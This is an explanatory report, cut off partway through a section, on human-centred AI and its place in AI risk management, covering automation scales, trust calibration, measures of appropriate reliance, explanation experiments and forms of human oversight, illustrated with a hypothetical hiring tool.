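# Human-centred AI concepts and their incorporation into AI risk management frameworks

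## Human-centred AI and AI risk management: the basics

Human-centred AI is research and design practice that builds AI systems around human needs, abilities, control and welfare. AI risk management is the work of identifying how an AI system could cause harm and making that harm less likely or less severe. Designers and psychologists shaped human-centred AI, while engineers, auditors and lawyers shaped most of AI risk management. The two fields overlap in governance documents. For example, a rule that requires a company to have a person oversee an AI system relies on assumptions about trust, attention and responsibility, which researchers in human-centred design have studied for decades.

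### From human factors to human-centred AI

Xu (2026) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that before the Second World War, engineers mostly trained operators to cope with machines as they were, and only after the war began designing machines to suit people. This change came from human factors engineering, also known as ergonomics, which studies how people interact with the other parts of a system and designs for human well-being as well as performance. Personal computers then brought machines that experts had designed for other experts to the general public. Human-computer interaction grew into its own field in the 1980s, and the psychologist Donald Norman and others proposed human-centred design to address this mismatch.

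The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, standardised the approach in *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999). Its successor is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), better known as ISO 9241-210, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The process has four activities: a design team works out who will use the system, for what and where; specifies what those users need; produces a design; and evaluates it, mainly by testing it with users. The team then repeats the process. Users take part throughout, and the team needs people from several disciplines. A newer part of the series, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2026), Part 222, guides organisations in assessing their own practice.

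Two details of ISO 9241-210 matter for AI. First, ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it, though it concedes that most people treat the terms as synonyms. Second, the standard is about making systems usable and does not cover health or safety in detail, so following it is not enough to manage a system's risks.

Human-centred AI extends this tradition to systems that learn from data and whose outputs designers cannot fully predict. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab on the matter in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that take the initiative on a user's behalf, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and control. In a later essay in *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) writes that the aim is "to amplify,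 rather than erode, human agency", and that people, never machines, are responsible for outcomes. He blames an "autonomy-first" approach for stock market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These cases show that autonomous designs can fail badly, but not that they fail more often than people do, because he does not compare failure rates.

In *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023) reduce the literature to eight design principles, including user control, transparency, safety and accountability. They also concede that the field has more philosophy than method, and that human factors specialists often join an AI project only after others have set the requirements.

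### Control and automation as separate axes

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale of automation that engineers still cite. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The scale has only one dimension, so each increase in automation reduces human control. The car industry's levels of driving automation are also one-dimensional.

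Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the line with two axes, so that a design can score high or low on each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano: the player does everything, and mastery is the point | Digital camera: the machine sets focus and exposure, the user frames the picture and can override the focus |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap: a simple device that acts alone once set | Airbag: it must fire before any person could decide |

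The usual goal is to combine high human control with high automation, as a camera does, but there are exceptions. Airbags have to deploy without waiting for a person's approval, and few pianists want automated help with playing. Shneiderman also warns against too much automation, as in the 737 MAX, whose designers let a flight-control system act on a single sensor, left the system out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. Too much human control is also dangerous, which is why aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

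The most instructive example is a pain-relief pump in four designs. The first is a plain morphine drip that gives a fixed amount. The second is an automated pump that chooses doses based on the time of day and body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The third has a trigger that the patient squeezes for a dose, with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses. Shneiderman's preferred version keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and adds a hospital control centre where staff monitor hundreds of pumps and review their logs.

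The patient arguably has less control over this last pump than over the one with only a trigger, since software now sets the dose. But more information is available, and more people can step in. "Human control" in the framework can therefore mean control by the user or control by an institution, and a system can increase one while reducing the other. Shneiderman admits that objective measures of control and autonomy do not exist yet, and that it is hard for people to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act. Cameras are also a favourable example because the photographer sees a bad picture at once and takes another, whereas many AI systems make mistakes that nobody sees.

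### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman's paper states, "Computers are not teammates", but many researchers disagree. This disagreement predates modern AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places Shneiderman in the tradition of Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment human abilities. The rival tradition goes back to J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined a "symbiosis" of people and computers.

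In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman argues for treating computers as tools rather than teammates. Computers cannot be legally or morally liable, so calling one a teammate blurs who is responsible. The metaphor also leads designers to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. For example, one team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing its surroundings, when a video feed would have given them more information faster. Shneiderman also argues that creative work comes from the people who operate the machines. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, similarly objects that calling software a "partner" encourages people to treat it as human.

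*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, makes the best case for treating AI as a teammate. It points out that a teammate need not resemble a person, since people work well in teams with dogs. Members of a team have different roles and depend on each other, but they need not have equal authority, so a machine can be a teammate and still take orders. The report also argues that designing for teamwork makes AI more human-centred, because it draws on three decades of research on what makes teams effective.

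The committee's own evidence is mixed, though. In one experiment, an artificial crew member helped two people control a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate with them but did not anticipate what they needed to know, so they had to ask, which caused delays. They then picked up its habits until coordination broke down across the whole crew. This could mean that machines need teamwork skills or that they make poor teammates. The committee lists as an open question whether models of human teams fit human-AI teams at all.

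AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little prompting, have given people who see AI as a teammate a new argument. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) argues that the view of technology as a tool "needs a refresh" because of them. Yet much of the research on human-AI "teams" studies more limited roles for AI. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers and found five main arrangements that were quite different from one another. Eight of the experiments each had a set-up that none of the others shared. In 18 experiments, the human's role was to accept or reject a recommendation. The AI advised in 32 and managed anyone in only 2. Findings from one arrangement may not carry over to another, so a governance document that cites "human-AI teaming" in general provides little evidence about any particular arrangement.

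The two camps disagree less about governance than their language suggests. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator provided that humans lead and keep the final authority, and Shneiderman could accept that condition, if not the wording. They still disagree about how to design the system. Under either approach, an organisation has to decide who can intervene and who is accountable for the result.

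### A hiring tool and the people around it

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 job applications a month and buys an AI tool to rank them. Two recruiters check the ranking, can move applicants up or down, and decide whom to interview. If each works 160 hours a month and does nothing else, they have just under two minutes per application.

Under EU law, the software firm is the **provider** because it develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the **deployer** because it uses the system under its own authority. The applicants are **affected persons**, people the system's output is about or affects. They never see the ranking, so a team that designed only for users would consider the recruiters and overlook the applicants.

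The recruiters provide **human oversight**, which means that they monitor an AI system and can intervene in its operation or its results. This report calls them **overseers**, while the draft European standard on human oversight uses "designated person". They are **in the loop** if a recruiter must approve each output before it takes effect. They are **on the loop** if the tool sends out rejections by itself while the recruiters monitor it and can intervene. With two minutes per application, recruiters who are formally in the loop may work much as if they were on the loop.

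**Trust** is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal in an uncertain situation. **Reliance** is the observable act of following the system's output. A recruiter who distrusts the tool may still rely on it because they are short of time. **Trustworthiness** refers to the properties of the system, and of the organisation behind it, that would justify trust. The aim is **appropriate reliance**, which means following the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. The best-known obstacle is **automation bias**, the tendency to give an automated output too much weight, by following its errors or by missing what it fails to flag.

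**Accountability** means that an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For example, an employer is accountable if it must justify its hiring to a court, but not if it only publishes a page about its values.

### Risk, and whose risk it is

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Managing risk is a cycle of five steps, and the hiring tool, with invented numbers, can serve as an example for all of them.

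1. **Identify.** The employer lists what could go wrong and for whom. One entry: the tool ranks good applicants too low, perhaps because it marks down gaps in a career.
2. **Estimate.** Recruiters read a random 500 of the 9,000 applications that the tool ranks lowest each month, without seeing the ranks. They find 15 that deserved an interview. That is 3%, or about 270 people a month. Severity is harder to put in figures. A lost chance of a job is serious, and more so if the same people lose it again and again because other employers use the same tool.
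3. **Evaluate.** The employer compares the estimate with a limit that it set beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. **Control.** A **risk control** is a measure that lowers the probability or the severity of a harm. The provider could stop the tool from using career gaps. The employer could have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications every week, or let applicants ask for a second look. If these measures bring the 270 down to 90, the 90 are the **residual risk**, the risk that remains after the controls.
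5. **Monitor.** The employer keeps measuring, because both the tool and the applicants change, and what it finds starts the cycle again.

Google Flu Trends, an example that Shneiderman uses, shows why the last step matters. Google launched it in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from web searches. It worked for a while, but the predictions went wrong after people began to search differently and Google changed its search algorithms. The company then shut the site down.

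Human oversight is a risk control in this cycle, and like any control it can fail. An employer that relies on its recruiters to catch bad rankings has to estimate how many they catch.

The cycle also does not specify whose harm counts. When the tool ranks a good applicant too low, the applicant loses a chance of a job, but the employer may lose nothing because another good applicant takes the post. The employer's own risks are lawsuits, fines, bad press and poor hires, which overlap only partly with the applicants' risks. Some measures reduce only the employer's risks, such as a contract under which the provider pays any damages. An organisation can therefore carry out all five steps conscientiously and still protect mainly itself.

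### Principles, frameworks, standards and laws

Governance documents differ in how firmly they bind, and principles bind least. The most influential example is the OECD AI Principles, which have no legal force. The governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the Principles, everyone who builds or runs AI systems should pursue inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, keep systems robust and safe, and be accountable. The 2024 revision replaced the phrase "capacity for human determination" with "human agency and oversight", and added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

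It also gives the employer no guidance on whether two recruiters are enough. Shneiderman raised this objection to reports on AI principles in general, of which there were more than 400 by 2021. He accepted principles such as "mitigate social biases", but argued that engineers also need specific guidelines and criteria for judging whether they have done a good job. Principles do spread a common vocabulary. For instance, EU legislators kept their legal definition of an AI system close to the OECD's.

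A voluntary framework also offers a method. The leading example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation may adopt all, some or none of it, and NIST issues no certificate. A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, contains **requirements**, which an organisation must meet to conform and an outside auditor can check. Most standards also contain **guidance**, which only recommends. The wording can differ by a single word, with "shall" marking a requirement and "should" marking guidance. An auditor may fail a company for giving its human overseers too little time to do their job only if the standard requires the company to provide that time.

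Companies must follow the law whether or not they sign up to it. The EU AI Act, which treats filtering job applications as a high-risk use, places duties on both the provider and the deployer, and authorities can fine those who neglect them. Legislators tend to write such duties in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The EU connects the two through **harmonised standards**, which are European standards made at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets the standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may choose another route, but it must then show for itself that the route satisfies the law.

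## Trust: matching reliance to what a system can do

The hiring tool's trustworthiness, the recruiters' trust in it and their reliance on it can each change while the other two stay the same.

Suppose the provider releases an update that makes the tool worse at judging foreign qualifications. The tool becomes less trustworthy, but the recruiters trust it as much as before until they notice bad rankings. If the provider only redesigns the screen, the recruiters may trust the tool more although the rankings are the same. If the number of applications doubles, the recruiters will probably rely on the tool more even if they don't trust it more.

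*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an account of these differences that many later researchers start from. In this account, people's beliefs about a machine produce trust, which is an attitude. Trust produces an intention to rely on the machine, and if circumstances allow, that intention leads to reliance, which is an action. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence can intervene along the way. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort. NIST's model of user trust also separates the user's attitude from the system's qualities.

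Experiments confirm that attitude and behaviour are only loosely connected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An employer that surveys its recruiters about trust will therefore learn rather little about how they use the tool.

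### Calibrated trust

Lee and See were responding to cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust is **calibrated** when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust, in Lee and See's usage, is trust that falls short of them.

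In this account, trust rests on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A recruiter might trust the hiring tool because its past rankings were good, because it weighs skills and experience sensibly, or because the provider built it for the kind of job on offer. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A recruiter who knows only the tool's record may give up on it after one absurd ranking, while a colleague who knows that it handles career gaps badly can check those applications and trust it on the rest.

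A person's trust should match a system's ability on each kind of case, as well as on average. The tool might be right about 95% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 65% of applicants for management jobs, with equal numbers of each. A recruiter who expects it to be right 80% of the time would then be perfectly calibrated overall, but would trust it too much on management applicants and too little on warehouse applicants. The recruiter's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. They also want trust to be specific to particular functions and to change when the machine's abilities change, for instance after a software update.

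People are not naturally good at matching their trust to what a system can do. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a machine's worst behaviour affected trust more than its typical behaviour, and early failures continued to reduce trust after reliability improved. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because operators could learn to work around the constant fault. Appearance also affected trust. Readers found a research article more trustworthy when it came with a formal photograph of its author, and people trusted an interface more when it had cool colours and a balanced layout.

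However, a trusting disposition does not seem to be the main problem. In one experiment, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". This can conflict with maximising the machine's performance. A complex algorithm may perform better but be so hard to understand that people misjudge it, in which case a simpler, less capable one could produce better results overall.

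### Warranted trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do, but the match can be luck. Suppose a recruiter assumes that all software is right about 90% of the time and happens to get a tool that is. The recruiter's trust is calibrated, but it would be the same if the tool were right 60% of the time.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore add the condition that trust is **warranted** only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a system because of its polished interface. The user may well be right to expect good results, since a large budget often pays for both a polished interface and a good model. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user would go on trusting the system.

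This definition suggests a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes with the system's quality, the more of it is warranted. An employer could hardly degrade a hiring tool in live use, but it could do so in a training session with old applications and see whether the recruiters notice.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. For a hiring tool, ranking applicants accurately is one contract and not discriminating by race is another. A recruiter may have good grounds for trusting the tool on accuracy but none for trusting it on discrimination, so asking only whether people "trust the AI" is too vague to be useful.

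Trust in their sense also requires that the person has something to lose. In credit scoring, a loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while an applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve. On this view, experiments do not measure trust when they ask people whether they trust a system on a trivial task where they have nothing to lose.

Warranted trust can come from understanding a system's reasoning and finding it sensible, or from evidence about its behaviour, such as test results, a record in real use or an expert's opinion. Few recruiters, and even fewer applicants, can inspect the model behind a hiring tool, so they mostly depend on evidence that others collect. Whether their trust is warranted then depends on the quality of the evaluation. A certificate gives them a reason to trust the tool only if a bad tool would have failed the test and the test cases resemble the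 applications the tool will process.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

It seems easy to measure appropriate reliance by counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But someone who ends up agreeing with right advice may have held the same view all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking for a judgement before the advice appears and another one afterwards. They then calculate two ratios:

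- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct when the advice is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first judgements that people keep when the advice is wrong.

People under-rely on an AI system when they fail to correct a mistake despite its correct advice, and over-rely on it when they give up a correct answer for its wrong advice. When the person is assigned to oversee the system, over-reliance of this kind is a form of automation bias.

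Suppose a recruiter sorts 100 applications into "interview" and "reject", then sees the tool's recommendation for each and makes a final decision. The figures below are invented.

| First judgement | Tool's advice | Applications | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 14 out of 20, or 0.7, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The recruiter gets 70 applications right alone and 78 with the tool, a net gain of 8. An employer that looks only at the net gain will miss the 6 new errors the recruiter made by following the tool. If those 6 applicants were good, they lost interviews they would have had without the tool.

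The tool alone would have got 80 right, so the recruiter made its results slightly worse. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person who keeps their answer whenever they and the tool agree from the start can improve on the tool only by rejecting more wrong advice than right advice. Here the recruiter rejected 4 pieces of wrong advice and 6 of right advice.

The two ratios have to be read together, since someone who always follows the tool scores 1 and 0, and someone who never does scores 0 and 1. It also helps to compare how often the person switches to the tool's answer when the tool is right and when it is wrong. This recruiter switched in 70% and 60% of those disagreements, respectively. The difference is only 10 percentage points, so the recruiter was mostly deferring to the tool, with little ability to tell good advice from bad.

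The measures have limits. Asking for a first judgement changes the task, because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the tool agree from the start, even though people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). In the table, the person and the tool both got 10 applications wrong, and nobody is likely to catch those errors.

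Judging whether someone relied on a system appropriately also requires knowing the right answer. Employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and for personal or moral advice there may be no single right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds three main approaches and little work on whether they are valid across fields. Results from studies that use different measures are therefore hard to compare.

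### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

The recruiter in the table did better than a person alone and worse than the tool alone, which is the usual pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

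Hedges' g measures the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. By this measure, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

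| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. In the hotel task, participants working alone did little better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis left the final decision to a person, which is how employers usually set up human oversight.

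Results also varied by type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, although the gain was not statistically significant. Only three experiments assigned the AI and the person separate parts of the work in advance.

These averages do not show that employers should remove people from decisions. The experiments varied widely, and many used crowdworkers on artificial tasks. They measured results such as accuracy and quality, but not whether anyone could be held accountable for the outcome. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation does not always know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. Still, adding a person to a system that outperforms them will not usually make its decisions more accurate, so an organisation that expects this benefit should test for it.

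### Explanations

Designers most often use explanations to help people tell a system's good advice from bad. In theory, a recruiter who sees that a hiring tool marked an applicant down for a career gap can recognise a bad reason and overrule it. But an explanation can also make bad advice more convincing by making the system look competent.

The evidence from before language models is mixed on whether explanations improve reliance. Schemmer and colleagues list ten comparisons from five earlier studies. Explanations improved reliance in three comparisons, made it worse in three and had no effect in four. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that AI advice helped people but explanations added no further benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

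Schemmer and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 200 people, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw a classifier's verdict, and could then change their answer. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that influenced the verdict. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it misclassified half of them, to observe how people responded to bad advice.

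| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first judgements corrected by right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right first judgements kept against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The improvement in corrections was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but the other two differences were not. Explanations therefore seem to have changed what people did without changing how much they trusted the classifier.

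Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it could also mean that participants tended to keep their own answers whether or not the classifier was right. Without explanations, participants switched to the classifier's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when it was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and about 30.6%, so people became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. But their final accuracy was still not significantly better than when they worked alone.

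Some types of explanation can make people rely on a system more, both when it is right and when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to correct more of their own mistakes than explanations that only listed important features. They also led people to abandon more right answers than no explanation did. The direction of these effects is clearer than their size, because the confidence intervals were wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the increase in corrected mistakes and 1.0% to 24.6% for the increase in abandoned right answers).

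Newer systems can explain their outputs in fluent prose, but people still rely on them too much or too little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations did not measurably help people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

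Some content in a model's response seems to help people notice errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources give readers something to check, and readers can spot a contradiction even if they don't know the answer. A provider can design a system to cite sources, but it can hardly count on wrong explanations being inconsistent.

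### Confidence displays

A system can also show how likely it is to be right. This works only if the figures are accurate, so that the system is right about 90% of the time when it displays 90%. Accurate figures would give people the resolution that Lee and See ask for, since a recruiter could accept recommendations with high figures and spend the time saved on those with low ones. An overconfident system would make things worse, because the recruiter would skip cases that needed checking.

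Early studies of automation suggested that people can adjust their reliance on a source when they know how reliable it is. Lee and See describe an experiment that used brightness to show the reliability of each source of information, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. In another, pilots who knew that a system for predicting aircraft paths was imperfect divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data.

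Later results are weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not, or between those with and without explanations. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so a well-designed display could still help on a particular task. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, got better results when they adapted the explanation to the AI's confidence.

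With language models, designers have tried highlighting the words the model was least certain about. The *Hallucinations* review describes an online experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. The experiment tested this highlighting, a permanent warning about reliance, and responses that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

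### Judging before seeing the advice

Explanations and confidence figures help only people who make the effort to think about them. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks. Some researchers have therefore tried to force people to think, using designs called cognitive forcing functions.

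In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. The 199 participants either made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, saw it only on request, or had to wait for it. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants liked them less, and people who enjoy thinking benefited more. An employer that uses such a design may therefore mostly help recruiters who were already likely to think carefully about the AI's recommendations.

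Forcing people to think can also make them too reluctant to change their minds. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that forcing functions may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues suspect this happened in their own experiment, where participants had to make their own judgment first and then rejected most of the correct advice.

It is also unclear whether the method works for longer pieces of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several versions with people who used AI to plan and draft texts, checking whether they found errors in faulty drafts and left sound ones alone. Few differences between the versions remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

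Requiring recruiters to judge every application before they see the hiring tool's ranking would use up much of the two minutes they have for each. The employer could instead require this for a random sample of applications, which would keep recruiters in practice and provide the data for both of Schemmer's measures. The employer cannot calculate these measures if recruiters always see the ranking first.

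### What language models change

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older AI that gave a single verdict. The same team has since built a self-updating version in which AI agents search for studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
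|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So the overall pattern has held as the technology changed. The second row is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results for generative AI came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, although a second AI agent from a different model family mostly agreed with the first.

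In contrast to the earlier findings, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations, and where people and AI divided the work, combinations did better, even compared with the better of the two alone. These comparisons are exploratory and do not establish causes. The result for explanations is also compatible with the experiments above. If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more will raise their average score, even if it makes them worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

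People can also argue with a language model, ask it questions and request another attempt. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, improved their results by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% alone, improved them by an estimated 16 points. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

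People switched from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions with GPT-4o and 25% with Llama, and from right to wrong on an estimated 8.6% and 12.3%, respectively. They also improved on questions that the model could not answer alone, which they could not have done by copying it.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants received advice and explanations but could not reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that conversation helps people deal with a model's errors, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and models. An experiment that randomly assigned people to conversation or one-way advice on the same questions would be more convincing. Many workplace tools, such as one that only ranks applicants, still give one-way advice.

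The reanalysis also found that people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgement was. A recruiter who gets excellent results with a good tool may just be deferring to it, and the employer will not find out until the tool gets worse. In the conversations, by contrast, the people who did best with the AI were better at working out what information it had, but no better than others when working alone. An employer therefore cannot assume that its best recruiters will also be the best at using the tool.

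Greater accuracy does not always lead people to rely on a system appropriately either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which some people kept rejecting a model's answers even though the answers were much more accurate than their own and came with explanations. Both models in Riedl and Weidmann's data date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones, so people may now find it harder to improve on an AI's results.

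The condition from Schemmer and colleagues shows why. Suppose a better hiring tool is right on 98 of 100 applications, and a recruiter at first disagrees with it on 30, of which the tool is right on 29. Even if the recruiter catches the one error, rejecting one correct recommendation leaves the final decisions no more accurate than the tool's own, and rejecting two makes them less accurate. To be more accurate than the tool, the recruiter would need to know which kinds of application it tends to get wrong and concentrate on those.

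## Human oversight: roles, powers and working conditions

Recruiters who know where the hiring tool goes wrong can help an applicant only if they have the power to change the result and the time to read the application. Whether they have this power and time depends on how the employer and the provider design the oversight.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

An organisation can keep people in the loop, on the loop or **in command**. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes being in command as holding ultimate authority over a system's objectives. Each arrangement gives people different powers over the hiring tool.

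| Arrangement | What they can stop | What they can change | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the loop:** a recruiter approves each rejection | A rejection, before it goes out | The applicant's place in the ranking | Little, but nothing has taken effect yet |
| **On the loop:** the tool sends rejections while a recruiter monitors it | Further rejections, after noticing a problem | Settings such as the cut-off score, if the provider allows it | A rejection, while the post is open and the applicant still wants it |
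| **In command:** the head of recruitment decides whether and how to use the tool | All use of the tool | Which jobs it covers and what it looks for | A month's rejections, by ordering a new review |

The labels alone are a poor guide to these powers. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of a person in the loop, a researcher confirms an AI system's choice of participants for a clinical trial. In their example of a person in command, a researcher does much the same job, approving, modifying or rejecting the system's predictions of safety risks. In their example of a person on the loop, the system processes reports of non-serious adverse events by itself and passes to the person any it cannot handle, such as those that might be serious. The person may therefore never hear about a difficult case that the system wrongly treats as easy.

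One overseer can rarely see everything that matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how a system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight of whether it meets legal and contractual duties. In one example, a system transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager is warned when the sound or transcript is poor and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Either the technician or the compliance officers can switch the scoring off.

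The hiring manager, who sees one applicant at a time, would probably not notice that a whole group scores too low. But when Gaube and colleagues wrote down who was responsible for what in this example, they found that dividing the work could lead two overseers to each leave a problem to the other.

### Automating each stage of a task separately

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale gives a system a single level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead divide a task into four stages. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the hiring tool, the stages would be:

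1. **Acquiring information:** collecting the applications and extracting qualifications and past jobs from each CV.
2. **Analysing it:** scoring each applicant against the job requirements.
3. **Choosing an action:** deciding whom to interview and whom to reject.
4. **Carrying it out:** sending the invitations and rejections.

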